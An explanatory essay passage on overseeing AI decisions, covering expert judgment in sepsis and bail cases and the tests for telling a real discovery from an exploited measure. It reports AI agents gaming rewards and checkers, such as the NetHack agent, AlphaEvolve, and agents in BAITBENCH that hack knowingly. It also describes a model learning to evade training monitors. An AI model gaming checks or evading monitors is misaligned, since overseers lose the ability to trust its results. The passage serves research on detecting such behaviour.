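| Doctors' decisions | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Admit if score is above 0 | 88% | 53% | 99% | 19% |
| Admit if score is above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% | 43% |
| Admit if score is above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The doctors were evidently trying to miss almost nobody who needed care, an aim that the share of correct decisions leaves out. They score poorly on that measure, but the most accurate rule would send home 27% of the patients who needed care. Compared with the rule that misses equally few, the doctors were slightly better at sending the right people home.

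The swapping test shows that the doctors also had information that the score leaves out. In 44 of 1,000 pairs of patients with identical values for all nine facts, swapping the two decisions would have changed the number of errors. In 42 of those 44 pairs, the doctors had admitted the patient who needed care and discharged the one who did not. Guesswork would produce a split that lopsided less than once in a billion tries. The extra information may have included whether the patient takes blood thinners, which doctors can ask about but the score does not include.

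The test shows that doctors know more than those nine facts, but it doesn't show that they know more than an algorithm with access to the whole medical record. With dozens of inputs, hardly any two patients are identical, so the test loses its power. Alur and colleagues also caution that the test ignores the effect of a decision on the outcome. An admitted patient may receive a treatment that they would have managed without if discharged, which would make the admission look wiser than it was. They argue that this is a smaller problem here because a different specialist usually decides on the treatment.

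Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, relaxed the need for identical pairs. They look for groups of cases in which no predictor of a chosen type can separate good outcomes from bad, and then test whether experts can. A companion paper, *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024), describes how to use the experts' opinions for those groups. On chest X-rays, radiologists were no better than algorithms on average, but for several conditions at least two radiologists beat the algorithms on a sizable minority of patients. An overseer who looked only at the averages could have dropped the radiologists and lost that advantage.

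Sometimes the information doctors act on is in the records but is lost when patients are grouped for the model. Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2021), in *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis*, grouped patients into states, as the AI Clinician's developers had. With ordinary grouping, doctors gave patients in septic shock much more vasopressor than other patients in the same state, so they were clearly acting on a difference that the grouping left out. This confounding biases a learned policy against treatment. When the researchers regrouped patients, giving more weight to features linked to treatment and outcome, the gap in doses shrank.

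### When extra information changes nothing

Information is useful to an overseer only if it could change what to do. Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, make this objection to the tests above. Let $b$ be the machine's probabilities for the possible conditions, $b_h$ the probabilities after hearing the expert's opinion $h$, and $r_a$ the rewards of action $a$ under each condition. The value of consulting the expert is

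$$\mathbb{E}_h\Big[\max_a\, r_a\cdot b_h\Big]-\max_a\, r_a\cdot b$$

For example, suppose a model estimates that a patient has a 40% chance of disease, and a radiologist's opinion will move this to either 20% or 60%, with equal probability. If a correct decision is worth 1 point whether or not the patient is ill, the best choice based on the model alone is to leave the patient untreated, for an expected score of 0.6. With the radiologist's opinion, the expected score rises to 0.7. Now suppose treating a sick patient is worth 5 points. Treatment is then the better choice at 20%, 40% and 60%. The radiologist's opinion is as informative as before, but it adds nothing to the expected score because it can't change the decision.

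Shah and colleagues found the same effect with five radiologists and 500 chest X-rays. When correctly clearing a healthy patient and correctly finding disease earned equal rewards, consulting the radiologist had no estimated value in 11% of the tenth of cases where a radiologist and the model disagreed most. When clearing a healthy patient was worth five times as much, that share rose to 97%. One weakness is that the researchers took the majority view of the other four radiologists as the truth, so a mistake common to radiologists would have counted as knowledge.

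The calculation also needs a reward, which may be what is in dispute. If the score leaves out a harm that the expert has noticed, the calculation will assign no value to consulting the expert about that harm.

### Why conduct alone cannot reveal aims

One response is to work out the experts' aims from what they do. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from observed behavior and looks for a reward $R$ under which that behavior would be best. If $\pi_E$ is the experts' policy, $R$ must satisfy

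$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Big]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{for every policy }\pi$$

Many rewards pass this test. Even a reward of zero everywhere passes, because it makes all policies equally good. The method therefore needs further assumptions to choose among the rewards that pass.

The method also assumes that the experts are close to optimal. Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* that this is often false in medicine, where skill and local protocols vary. If doctors habitually give too much fluid, the method will infer that giving fluid is one of their goals.

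A common variation allows for mistakes by assuming that experts choose better actions more often, with probability proportional to $e^{\beta Q(s,a)}$. $Q$ is the action's long-run value to the expert, and $\beta$ measures how reliably the expert picks the best action. Behavior depends only on the product $\beta Q$, so an expert who cares a great deal but chooses carelessly will act exactly like one who cares half as much and has twice the $\beta$.

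The bail case shows why more data would not help. A judge might jail everyone whose true risk of missing court is above 20%. That judge may estimate risk correctly and accept a risk of up to 20%, or may accept up to 40% but believe every defendant is twice as risky as they really are. The decisions would be the same in every case, so no record of them can show which explanation is right.

Distinguishing a judge's mistakes about risk from unusual aims takes other evidence or added assumptions. An overseer could ask the judge to write down a risk estimate for each defendant and compare the estimates with what happened. The overseer could also rule out some aims in advance, for example by assuming that certain facts about a defendant can affect the judge's estimate of risk but not what the judge wants. Rambachan (2024) used assumptions of this kind in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational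 Data* and estimated that at least 20% of New York judges made systematic mistakes about risk. That result allows for a wide range of preferences among judges, so it answers part of the criticism of the original bail study, but someone who rejects the assumptions can still attribute the same behavior to unusual aims.

### Moving the reward toward the experts

Researchers can also add a suspected aim to the machine's reward and see whether its policy moves closer to the experts'. Liu, Greenstein and colleagues did this for sepsis. Their first policy, like the AI Clinician, was rewarded only for survival. They re-estimated its treatment values on many resampled versions of the data and rejected any treatment that was, with 99% confidence, worse than the best one. By this standard, 69.9% of doctors' decisions were wrong.

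They then added a reward every four hours for any fall in the patient's predicted risk of death, which is closer to what doctors aim for when stabilizing a patient. The share of rejected decisions fell to 64.0%, and the average recommended fluid dose fell from 485 to 419 ml per four hours. This suggests that doctors were partly pursuing short-term stability, but the shift is small and has other possible explanations. More frequent rewards give an algorithm more to learn from, which could bring it closer to any sensible policy. Noisier estimates would also reduce the share of rejected decisions, even if the policy stayed the same.

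Tan and colleagues tried to learn the whole reward from doctors' notes. A language model read the discharge summaries of sepsis patients and rated each hospital stay from 1 to 5. The researchers then trained a reward function on pairs of stays, so that the better-rated stay in each pair would tend to have the higher total. If $R(\tau)$ is the total reward over stay $\tau$, the modeled probability that stay $i$ is better than stay $j$ is

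$$P(i\succ j)=\frac{e^{R(\tau_i)}}{e^{R(\tau_i)}+e^{R(\tau_j)}}$$

If one stay scores one point higher than another, it has a 73% probability of being the better stay. Pairs of stays had more weight when their ratings were further apart and when the notes contained more about sepsis treatment.

Three clinicians also rated 150 of the summaries, and the language model's ratings agreed with theirs about as well as theirs agreed with one another. The learned reward also tracked recovery better than a reward based on survival alone. Its correlation with the number of days a patient spent alive and without organ support in the first week was 0.48, compared with 0.38 for the survival reward. When the researchers shuffled the ratings among patients before training, the correlation vanished.

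It is less clear whose aims the reward captures. The researchers told the language model what each rating meant, including that a sudden, possibly avoidable death was worse than a slow, expected one. The notes supplied the facts of each stay, but much of the ranking came from these instructions. Doctors also write discharge summaries after they know how the patient fared, so a sound decision followed by bad luck may receive a low rating.

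Patients did better when their doctors' choices were closer to the resulting policy's, even after adjustment for how sick they were at the start. For each standard deviation of distance from the policy, they had 0.84 fewer days without organ support. The pattern also appeared, more weakly, in records from an Amsterdam hospital. But, as with the AI Clinician, distance from the policy may partly reflect how ill a patient became. Tan and colleagues describe their results as associations and not as proof of benefit.

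Closer agreement with doctors does not by itself show that a reward has improved, because a reward for copying doctors would produce perfect agreement whether or not the doctors were right. If adding an aim to the reward increases agreement, that suggests doctors pursue the aim, but an overseer still has to ask whether it serves the patient. If doctors try to raise blood pressure beyond the point at which it improves survival, a reward for higher pressure will teach the machine the same mistake and remove the disagreement that might have exposed it.

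## Which tests separate a discovery from an exploited measure?

NetHack is a 1987 computer game in which the player explores a dungeon full of monsters. One standard task for AI agents is to find the Oracle, a character who lives several levels down. *Motif* (2023) reports an agent with a success rate of about 30% on this task, though Dharna and colleagues give the rate as 40% and call it unprecedented. No earlier method had made meaningful progress without learning from human play. The agent earned 50 points for reaching the Oracle, plus rewards for game messages that a language model had judged to be signs of progress, such as "The door opens."

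The agent almost never left the first level. It survived there for thousands of turns until it met a monster called a yellow mold, which it killed. It then ate the corpse, which made it hallucinate. In NetHack, a hallucinating player sees monsters as randomly chosen other characters. The agent stayed near a monster without attacking it until the monster happened to look like the Oracle. The success-detection software checked only which character appeared to be next to the agent, so it marked the task complete.

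The researchers found this out by inspecting what the agent did, since the success rate did not show it. They then changed the task so that finding the Oracle while hallucinating did not count. Agents trained on the new version still succeeded, though less often, so the training method could produce agents that did the real task, even though the first agent had not.

In CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, the measure was accurate but did not reflect what the trainers wanted. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) explains that players earn points by hitting targets along the course. An agent trained to maximize points learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets whenever they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent averaged 20% more points than human players without finishing the race. This strategy would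 count as a discovery for someone who wanted only points.

The tests below rely on more than appearances, because a discovery can look wrong to experts, as AlphaGo's move 37 did. Appearances are enough to judge the boat in flames, which Laidlaw (2025) used in *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking* to illustrate that "you kind of know it when you see it".

| Test | If the gain is a discovery | If the gain is an exploit |
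|---|---|---|
| Read the full record of the agent's actions | The actions could achieve the goal, however odd they look | A step that the goal requires is missing |
| Use a measure that played no part in training | It improves too | It stays flat or gets worse |
| Close the suspected loophole | Most of the gain survives | The gain disappears |
| Move to another simulator or site | The gain carries over | The gain disappears |
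| Change the reward's weights or add an omitted cost | The policy stays ahead over a wide range | A small, reasonable change puts it behind |
| Optimize harder | The proxy reward and the independent measure rise together | The proxy reward rises while the other measure stalls or falls |

### Reading the full record

Dharna and colleagues describe researchers training teams of agents to fight small battles in StarCraft II, a war game. The rewards were going up, so the researchers thought the agents were learning to fight. When they watched the battles, they saw that the agents had learned to leave the area in which they had control. The game's built-in AI then took over and fought competently for them.

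Readers of these records only had to notice that the NetHack agent never went down the stairs and that the StarCraft agents never fought. They did not need to judge whether each action was good. Move 37 skipped no such step, so the record alone could not have shown whether it was a good move. Rejecting every action that looks strange would also mean rejecting discoveries like Move 37.

Training can also shape what an observer sees. In one experiment, people judged from video clips how well a robot hand grasped an object. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, so it only appeared to hold it. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

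People are also tempted to read only a few records when each one is long. If an agent uses an exploit in 1 game out of 50, someone who reads 20 games has a 67% chance of missing it.

### Using a measure that training never touched

In a 2002 experiment, Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary search to design a circuit that would oscillate 25,000 times a second. The score rewarded circuits for producing any signal, matching that frequency, and staying steady over a two-millisecond sample, or only 50 cycles. One circuit earned a nearly perfect score, but an oscilloscope showed that its frequency fluctuated rapidly. The circuit had become a radio receiver, amplifying signals from nearby computers. The oscilloscope measured the same output as the score, but the search had optimized only for the score.

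The NetHack research also produced a result that passes this test. Agents trained only on the language model's judgments of game messages, with no reward for the game's score, scored higher than agents trained directly on the score. Training did not reward them for exploiting flaws in the score, so their higher scores are good evidence that they had learned real skills. The same method also produced the hallucinating agent, so an overseer has to judge each policy on each task rather than the method as a whole.

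NetHack's score is a flawed measure of progress in the game. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and repeatedly killed monsters instead of trying to win. An independent measure can confirm that a gain is real, but this doesn't show that it is the gain people want.

A measure also stops being independent if designers use it to choose among policies, because they will then tend to pick policies that exploit its errors. Even an independent measure can be biased against discoveries. Professional opinion in March 2016 was independent of AlphaGo's training, but professionals would have judged move 37 a mistake.

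### Closing the loophole

After closing a loophole, an overseer can rescore the existing policy or train a new one, and the results can be very different. Under the corrected NetHack rule, the original agent would have scored close to zero because it almost never left the first level, while newly trained agents had some success. Rescoring shows whether the existing policy was relying on the loophole, so anyone deciding whether to use that policy needs the rescored result. Retraining shows whether the training method can work without the loophole.

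The fusion researchers in Lausanne retrained their controller without the coils that had worried the physicists, and it still held the plasma. This is the best outcome for an overseer because it removes the objection and keeps the benefit.

Even if the gain disappears when the loophole is closed, the policy was not necessarily exploiting the measure. A ban on fifth-line shoulder hits would presumably weaken AlphaGo in some games, although the move is legitimate. The overseer needs a reason to consider the loophole illegitimate other than that the policy benefits from it. The hallucination was easy to classify because the Oracle was not there.

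A gain that survives closing one loophole may depend on another. The StarCraft researchers at first rewarded damage to the enemy's shields, which regenerate over time, so the agents learned to let the shields recover and then damage them again. According to Dharna and colleagues, the agents learned to run out of bounds after the researchers fixed this.

### Moving to another simulator or site

Ha and Schmidhuber trained a neural network to imitate the video game Doom, then trained an agent inside the imitation. The agent scored well by moving in ways that stopped the monsters from firing and put out fireballs as they formed, which does not work in the real game. It had access to the imitation's internal memory, which helped it find situations where the imitation was wrong. Ha and Schmidhuber warned that such a policy will usually fail in the real environment, so running it there is an effective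 test of whether the agent has exploited the imitation.

Trying a strategy in a second setting is a weaker test when both settings share a flaw. The attack that beat KataGo also worked on other Go programs without further training, so its success against a second program did not show that the attacker could play Go well. A discovery can also fail this test because it depends on local conditions. Diplodocus's naval opening as Germany works while French players see no threat in it, and could fail against players who do.

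It helps to predict which local condition the gain depends on, then change only that condition. Switching off the nearby computers would have been a better test of the evolved circuit than moving it to another laboratory, which would probably have had computers too.

### Varying weights and omitted costs

Suppose a policy gains $G$ points of proxy reward over expert practice but causes $H$ more units of a harm that the reward omits. The policy is better overall only if each unit of harm costs less than

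$$\lambda^*=\frac{G}{H}$$

points. The overseer can then ask whether the harm is plausibly that cheap. In CoastRunners, if human players average 100 points and always finish, the agent averages 120 and never does. A bonus of more than 20 points for finishing would put the humans ahead. Anyone who cares about the race would surely value finishing it at more than that.

Designers can also check whether a gain comes from bonuses that they added to make learning easier. DeepMind (2020) notes that such bonuses can change which policy is best unless they are "potential-based". A potential-based bonus for moving from situation $s$ to situation $s'$ has the form

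$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

where $\Phi$ measures progress, such as distance along the course, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With no discounting, a boat that circles back to where it started gains exactly as much as it loses, so going around in circles earns nothing. If a policy's advantage vanishes when designers switch to a bonus of this kind, the advantage came from the old bonus and not from the task.

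Testing only one variation can miss a flaw in the measure. The NetHack researchers reworded the language model's instructions for judging game messages, with almost no change in meaning. Agents trained on the resulting rewards went down into the dungeon and looked for the real Oracle, even though the faulty check was still in place. If the researchers had tried only the new wording, they might never have learned about the loophole.

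The test can also count against a discovery that involves a real trade-off. A drug that saves lives but causes nausea will rank below no treatment if nausea is weighted heavily enough. Varying the weights shows where the ranking changes, but people still have to decide which weights are right.

### Optimizing harder

Paul Christiano's team at OpenAI accidentally overtrained a language model on a reward for positive sentiment. The model learned to steer every story it continued toward a wedding party. In one case it ended the story, inserted a section break, and started an unrelated story about a wedding. The reward model evidently scored weddings very highly, and the policy sacrificed almost everything else to include them.

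An overseer can save copies of a policy during training and score each copy on both the proxy reward and an independent measure. If the proxy reward keeps rising while the independent measure falls, further training is probably exploiting the proxy. The overseer can also go back to an earlier copy, which is not possible with a single test at the end.

The two measures can diverge even when the policy isn't exploiting either one. The independent measure may be noisy, or the policy may already be close to the best possible result on it. A policy pursuing a long-term gain may also look worse on a short-term measure. Even if both measures rise together, they may diverge under stronger optimization. NetHack agents trained only on the task's reward never found the hallucination trick that fooled the task's success check. Agents helped by a language model did find it, and their rate of apparent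 success was much higher with a 70-billion-parameter model than with a 13-billion or 7-billion one.

### Exact checkers in mathematics and code

In mathematics, a computer can sometimes check the true objective directly. FunSearch, a DeepMind program from 2023, repeatedly used a language model to write and revise short programs, keeping those that scored well. One problem it worked on was finding large cap sets, which are sets of points in a grid with three positions along each dimension, where no three points lie on a line (lines may wrap around the edges). In eight dimensions, the largest known cap set had 496 points, and FunSearch found one with 512. For any two points $a$ and $b$, the only other point on their line is $-(a+b)$, with each coordinate reduced modulo 3. A computer can quickly confirm that this third point is absent from the set for all 130,816 pairs. This check applies the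 definition of a cap set, so the search could not pass it by exploiting a gap between the measure and the objective.

FunSearch's successor, AlphaEvolve, usually evolves programs that search for a mathematical object. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tried it on 67 problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025). It improved slightly on the best known result in 23 and matched it in 36, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). But the researchers also saw the search exploit flaws in their checkers, which they call a "cheating phenomenon".

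One documented case tested whether AlphaEvolve could rediscover a known result about graphs. A graph is a set of points, some of which are joined by edges, and three points that are all joined to one another form a triangle. The problem is to find the smallest possible share of triangles for each share of edges. AlphaEvolve had to supply 100 graphs. The checker plotted each graph by its share of edges and its share of triangles, then joined neighboring points on the plot with straight lines. A smaller area under the lines meant a better score.

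The flaw was that the straight lines gave credit for graphs that cannot exist. A graph with half of all possible edges can have zero triangles, and one with two thirds of the edges must have at least 22.2% of all possible triangles. Halfway between those points, at 58.3% of the edges, the straight line passes through 11.1%, but the proven minimum there is 11.9%. AlphaEvolve spaced its graphs to include as much of the impossible area below the minimum as it could.

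The researchers noticed the loophole because the score was better than the proven optimum. If the problem had been open, the same score could have looked like a new record. They replaced the straight lines with bounds that hold for every graph, because the minimum share of triangles never falls as edges are added and rises at most three times as fast as the share of edges. With this checker, AlphaEvolve converged on the right answer, which confirmed that the search could solve the problem without the loophole.

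In other problems, Georgiev and colleagues closed likely loopholes in advance. When they searched for cylinders that all touch one another, they counted only contacts inside a box of limited size, because the search could otherwise have used nearly parallel cylinders to exploit rounding errors. According to *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), the jobs that remain for mathematicians include designing scores that reflect the intended mathematics.

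People can also draw too broad a conclusion from a correct check. In a problem about sums and products, AlphaEvolve's construction seemed to beat a benchmark, but Georgiev and colleagues concluded that the improvement came from the small size of the sets they tested and would not matter for very large ones. A claim about all sizes needs a proof. For one problem in three dimensions, a second AI system proved that AlphaEvolve's construction worked, and a third translated the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The four-dimensional proof was too hard for the third system, so the researchers checked it by hand.

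Checkers for computer code are usually less complete, because they run a program on a limited set of tests. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) cites a Sakana AI system meant to speed up programs for graphics processors. The system appeared to make one program run 100 times faster, but it had exploited the evaluation code to bypass the check for correct output.

### Benchmarks with planted shortcuts

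Researchers now plant loopholes deliberately to measure how often language-model agents use them. Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, gave agents three prediction tasks with made-up data. Each agent could see its score on a public test set but not on a second, held-out set that lacked the shortcut. In one task, the value to predict was

$$y=\beta^{\top}x+b_e+\text{noise}$$

where $x$ is a list of 50 features and $b_e$ is a fixed amount for each entity $e$, such as a user or a device. An agent could learn $\beta$ honestly. But the same entities appeared in the training data and the public test, so it could also look up each entity's past values, which gave a better public score. The held-out set had new entities, for which the lookup was useless. Another task had near-copies of the test cases in the training data. In the last, the labels were coin flips, so nobody could honestly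 expect to do better than 50%.

The researchers ran seven agents about 180 times each. Two language models judged every run, and in 57.1% of their decisions they found that the agent had hacked the reward. The rate by agent ranged from 20.8% for Kimi K2.5, which often did not engage with the task, to 76.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. The rate was 82.5% on the task with repeated entities and 16.3% on the coin flips. When the instructions warned against such shortcuts, the overall rate fell only from 60.2% to 54.0%. All seven models are older than the strongest models of late 2026.

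The agents usually recognized what they were doing, so most of this hacking was not an innocent mistake about what the data could support. Another judge reviewed the runs that both judges had classed as hacking for signs of awareness, such as the agent naming the shortcut or questioning the method. Six of the seven agents showed awareness in at least 88% of those runs, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, which showed it in all of them. The seventh, Kimi K2.5, showed it in about half.

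The held-out set gives a clear signal, but only if the overseer looks at the size of the drop. In the two tasks that asked for a number, all the hacked runs did worse on the held-out set, but so did 72.4% of the honest ones. A rule that flagged any drop would therefore have flagged most honest runs. The median increase in error was 1.005 for hacked runs and 0.012 for honest runs. The judges agreed with each other in 93.6% of cases, but less often on the coin flips, where one found hacking in 11.7% of runs and the other in 21.0%. They could also see the held-out scores, so their agreement with those scores is not independent evidence.

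BAITBENCH could label a legitimate method as hacking if the true objective were different. A company that wants predictions for its existing customers should use each customer's past values. Looking up those values is an exploit only if the purpose is to predict for new customers, and half of the runs included no instruction about which customers to predict for.

Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, detect hacks without judges by adding a simulated file system to text-based games. They hide the solution in a file, put a bug in the game's code, or let the agent read or edit its opponent's instructions. Software records whether the agent uses one of these planted hacks. Each of 12 models played five series of three games in each environment, and on average they used a hack in 17.2% of the series. The averages for individual models ranged from 8.5% for GPT-5.4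 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast.

How often a model used one kind of hack poorly predicted how often it used another. For example, GPT-5.4 mini never opened the hidden solution but exploited the planted bug in 40% of series. Most models hacked more on harder games, where people most want a discovery. Explicitly forbidding hacks made them less common but did not eliminate them.

Automatic detection is consistent, but it still depends on the designers' definition of a hack. Opening the hidden solution counts as a hack, even if the agent was only looking through the files and didn't use it. The detector won't flag a legitimate new strategy unless the strategy involves one of the planted hacks. But it won't flag a new exploit either, so an agent that found an unplanned bug would appear to have won honestly.

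### Detecting hacks by measuring effort

Outside a benchmark, nobody knows in advance where the loophole is. Wang and colleagues look instead for answers that took too little work. Their method, TRACE, cuts off a model's written reasoning at various points, makes the model answer immediately, and records the average proxy reward. If $\hat R(u)$ is the reward after a fraction $u$ of the reasoning, the score is the area under the curve,

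$$\int_0^1 \mathbb{E}\big[\hat R(u)\big]\,du$$

TRACE scores a response at about 0.1 if the model can give a rewarded answer only after 90% of its reasoning, and at about 0.9 if it can do so after 10%. The higher score suggests that the rest of the reasoning was unnecessary. TRACE flags a response that scores above the same model's average from before training.

The researchers trained small models on mathematics and coding problems with planted loopholes, such as a problem number that was really the answer. They identified hacks by changing the clue or removing the loophole and checking whether the answer still earned a reward. They rated detectors by F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of hacks caught, and is 1 for a perfect detector. On mathematics, TRACE scored close to 1.0, compared with about 0.7 for a language model that read the full reasoning.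 On code, TRACE scored only 0.6, though the language model stayed below 0.1. If the two shares were equal, an F1 of 0.6 would mean that 4 flags in 10 were false.

TRACE cannot work when a model writes no reasoning, as happened with the smallest model in one of the coding experiments. It is also the method here most likely to mistake a discovery for an exploit. It counts reaching an answer with little of the reasoning as a sign of cheating, but a model that learned a valid shortcut for a whole class of problems would also need less of its reasoning, so TRACE could flag it. The honestly trained models in the experiments kept low TRACE scores, but they were learning to solve ordinary problems, not finding new methods. A flag is therefore a good reason to remove the suspected clue and try again, not to reject the answer.

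### Monitors during training

A detector may work well until training starts to reward policies for evading it. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied this with a small language model, Qwen3-4B. In their main experiment, the model had to write code that passed tests, but it could overwrite the tests. They penalized it whenever a monitor detected hacking. One monitor was a much larger language model that read the code. Another was a probe, a small network that read the model's internal activity. They set both to raise false alarms on 5% of honest examples in a validation set.

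Most of the training runs still ended in reward hacking, and the model learned to make its hacks look legitimate. With the larger language model as monitor, the share of hacks followed by an explanation rose from 5% to 29%, and the share that printed labeled test cases rose from 5% to 21%. In runs with the probe as monitor, the model first found hacks that the probe already missed, and later its internal activity changed so that the probe missed more.

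The monitors' accuracy before training poorly predicted how well they held up during it. Wong and colleagues also simulated monitors that knew the right answer but gave the wrong one at random in 10% or 30% of cases. These did at least as well as real monitors of the same or higher initial accuracy, because random errors have no pattern for a policy to learn. With the 90% accurate version, a hack received an average reward of 0.8, while an honest attempt received about 1.25 even after penalties for false alarms. An independent measure is therefore most useful when it is kept out of the reward. If an overseer has to train against one monitor, it makes sense to reserve a different one for the final check.

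When hacks are rare, most of a monitor's flags can be wrong even if its false-alarm rate is only 5%. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 solutions are hacks and the monitor catches 18 of them. It also flags 49 of the 980 legitimate solutions, so nearly three quarters of its flags are wrong. The false-alarm rate could be higher for novel solutions, because the 5% was measured on the legitimate examples in the validation set, and an unusual solution may resemble a hack more than it resembles those examples. Researchers could test this by running a monitor on solutions known to be new and correct, such as the program that produced FunSearch's cap set, and counting how many it flags.

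## Can explanations and expert review settle the disagreement?

When an AI system's choice looks wrong to an expert, we can ask for the system's reasons and let the expert decide. This helps only if experts can recognize a good choice they would not have made, as well as reject a bad one. Experiments with intensive-care doctors show that they stop most of the dangerous advice, but provide little evidence about whether they would accept a real discovery. There is better evidence from chess and theoretical physics, where experts can work through an unfamiliar idea and check it themselves.

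### How AI advice changes prescriptions

Some of the AI Clinician's developers have tested how its advice affects doctors. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, showed 86 intensive-care doctors a series of sepsis cases on a computer. For each patient, the doctors chose doses of fluid and vasopressor for the next hour. In some cases they saw only the patient's data. In others they also saw the doses that other doctors had given similar patients, the AI Clinician's recommended doses, or those recommendations with an explanation.

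The table shows how far the average prescription for the same patient moved, compared with doctors who saw only the data.

| Extra information | Fluid, ml per hour | Vasopressor, micrograms per kg per minute |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI doses | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI doses with an explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

The shifts were statistically significant for the AI doses, with or without an explanation, but not for other doctors' doses. The figures count a change in either direction as positive, so random variation would produce some shift even if the extra information had no effect. The true effect of the AI doses is therefore probably smaller than the shifts in the table.

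The explanation made no measurable difference, and doctors spent about 80 seconds on each case with or without it. The AI Clinician sorts patients into 750 groups, and the explanation listed the five measurements on which the patient came closest to the group's average. It may have made no difference partly because doctors could see from this list why the patient belonged in that group, but not why patients in that group should get the recommended dose. Critics had found a similar gap in the system's earlier feature rankings.

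Some doctors said the listed measurements did not seem physiologically plausible. Nagendran and colleagues see a paradox: an AI system may be valuable because it finds patterns that doctors miss, but an explanation based on those patterns is unlikely to persuade a doctor who judges it by how familiar it sounds.

Doctors rated the explanations at about 2 out of 5 for usefulness. Neither these ratings nor the doctors' attitudes to AI predicted how closely they followed the explained advice. An overseer who wants to know whether explanations affect decisions should therefore measure the decisions rather than rely on what doctors report.

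The experiment measured how much the advice influenced doses, not whether it improved them, because nobody knows the best doses for these patients. Nagendran and colleagues also cite studies in which the advice was known to be bad. In one, only 10% of 50 general practitioners disagreed with wrong AI advice about a skin problem. In another, explanations did not protect clinicians from deliberately poor recommendations about which psychiatric drugs to choose. In an experiment outside medicine, adding an explanation made people follow the AI more, but a good explanation had no more effect than a poor one.

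### How much unsafe advice do doctors catch?

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 38 intensive-care doctors in a simulated ward, with a mannequin as the patient, a working monitor, and a researcher playing the nurse. For each of six patients with sepsis, the doctors chose doses before and after seeing a recommendation. The researchers had written the recommendations, but the doctors believed they came from an AI system that had done well on past records and had not been tested on new patients. Each doctor received four safe recommendations and two unsafe ones, such as a large increase in vasopressor for a patient with leaking heart valves and high blood pressure.

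The researchers then asked the doctors whether they would stop each recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out. Doctors stopped 83% of the 76 unsafe recommendations (95% interval 75% to 91%) and 29% of the 152 safe ones (21% to 37%). The study's abstract gives 92% for unsafe recommendations, but that includes doctors who asked for a senior opinion instead of stopping the recommendation themselves. Doctors with less than five years of intensive-care experience asked for a second opinion 70% of the time, compared with 28% for senior doctors.

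A third of the recommendations in this study were unsafe, which would be far too high a rate for a real system. If only 1 in 10 were unsafe and doctors behaved the same way, then out of 1,000 recommendations they would stop 83 of the 100 unsafe ones and 261 of the 900 safe ones. Only 24% of the advice they stopped would be unsafe, so a doctor's objection would be fairly weak evidence that the advice was dangerous. Letting doctors stop it might still be sensible, because the patient would get ordinary treatment instead, but the hospital would lose any benefit from the safe advice they stopped.

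The catch rate may also overstate how often doctors would catch less obvious errors. Festor and colleagues defined unsafe advice as extreme overdosing or underdosing, and acknowledge that this could inflate the result. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, a companion paper, reports that doctors in a pilot study agreed with 93% of the safe and unsafe labels. The experiment therefore tested whether doctors could spot advice that other doctors already considered dangerous. It could not show how they would respond to advice that looks dangerous but works, which is the case an overseer most needs to understand.

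Festor and colleagues call this problem the "mysterious oracle dilemma". An AI system's unfamiliar advice may be better on average but occasionally harmful, and the doctor gets no context for telling the good advice from the harmful.

Explanations did not seem to help with the unsafe advice. The screen showed four kinds, including the predicted change in the patient's risk of death and the past patients who had most influenced the recommendation. The 19 doctors whose eye-tracking glasses worked glanced at the AI screen 37% more often after unsafe advice than after safe advice, but they did not look more often at the explanations or at the patient's chart and monitor. They probably judged the advice mainly by the dose itself.

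Colleagues can also weaken a review. In one of the two unsafe cases, the nurse tried up to three times, following a script, to change the doctor's mind. Two of the 38 doctors, both junior, then accepted unsafe advice they had first decided to stop. Two doctors are too few to estimate how often this would happen on a real ward.

A larger experiment suggests that doctors can do more than accept or reject advice. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) first checked an AI system against the records of 6,928 sepsis patients. Its recommendations improved on the original doctors' decisions overall, but did significantly worse in complex cases. The researchers then gave 228 American critical-care physicians advice on six complex decisions. Those who saw simple recommendations chose the optimal treatment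 56.3% of the time, compared with 31.8% if they had always followed the advice.

These figures imply that the physicians found the optimal treatment in at least 36% of the decisions where the advice was wrong. Physicians who received less prescriptive advice chose the optimal treatment only 42.9% of the time. Sivaraman and colleagues think a definite recommendation, even a weak one, prompted physicians to reconsider their own assessment. If so, disagreement can be useful even when the machine is wrong. However, the result depends on how the study defined optimal treatment, and doctors have no agreed standard for many sepsis decisions.

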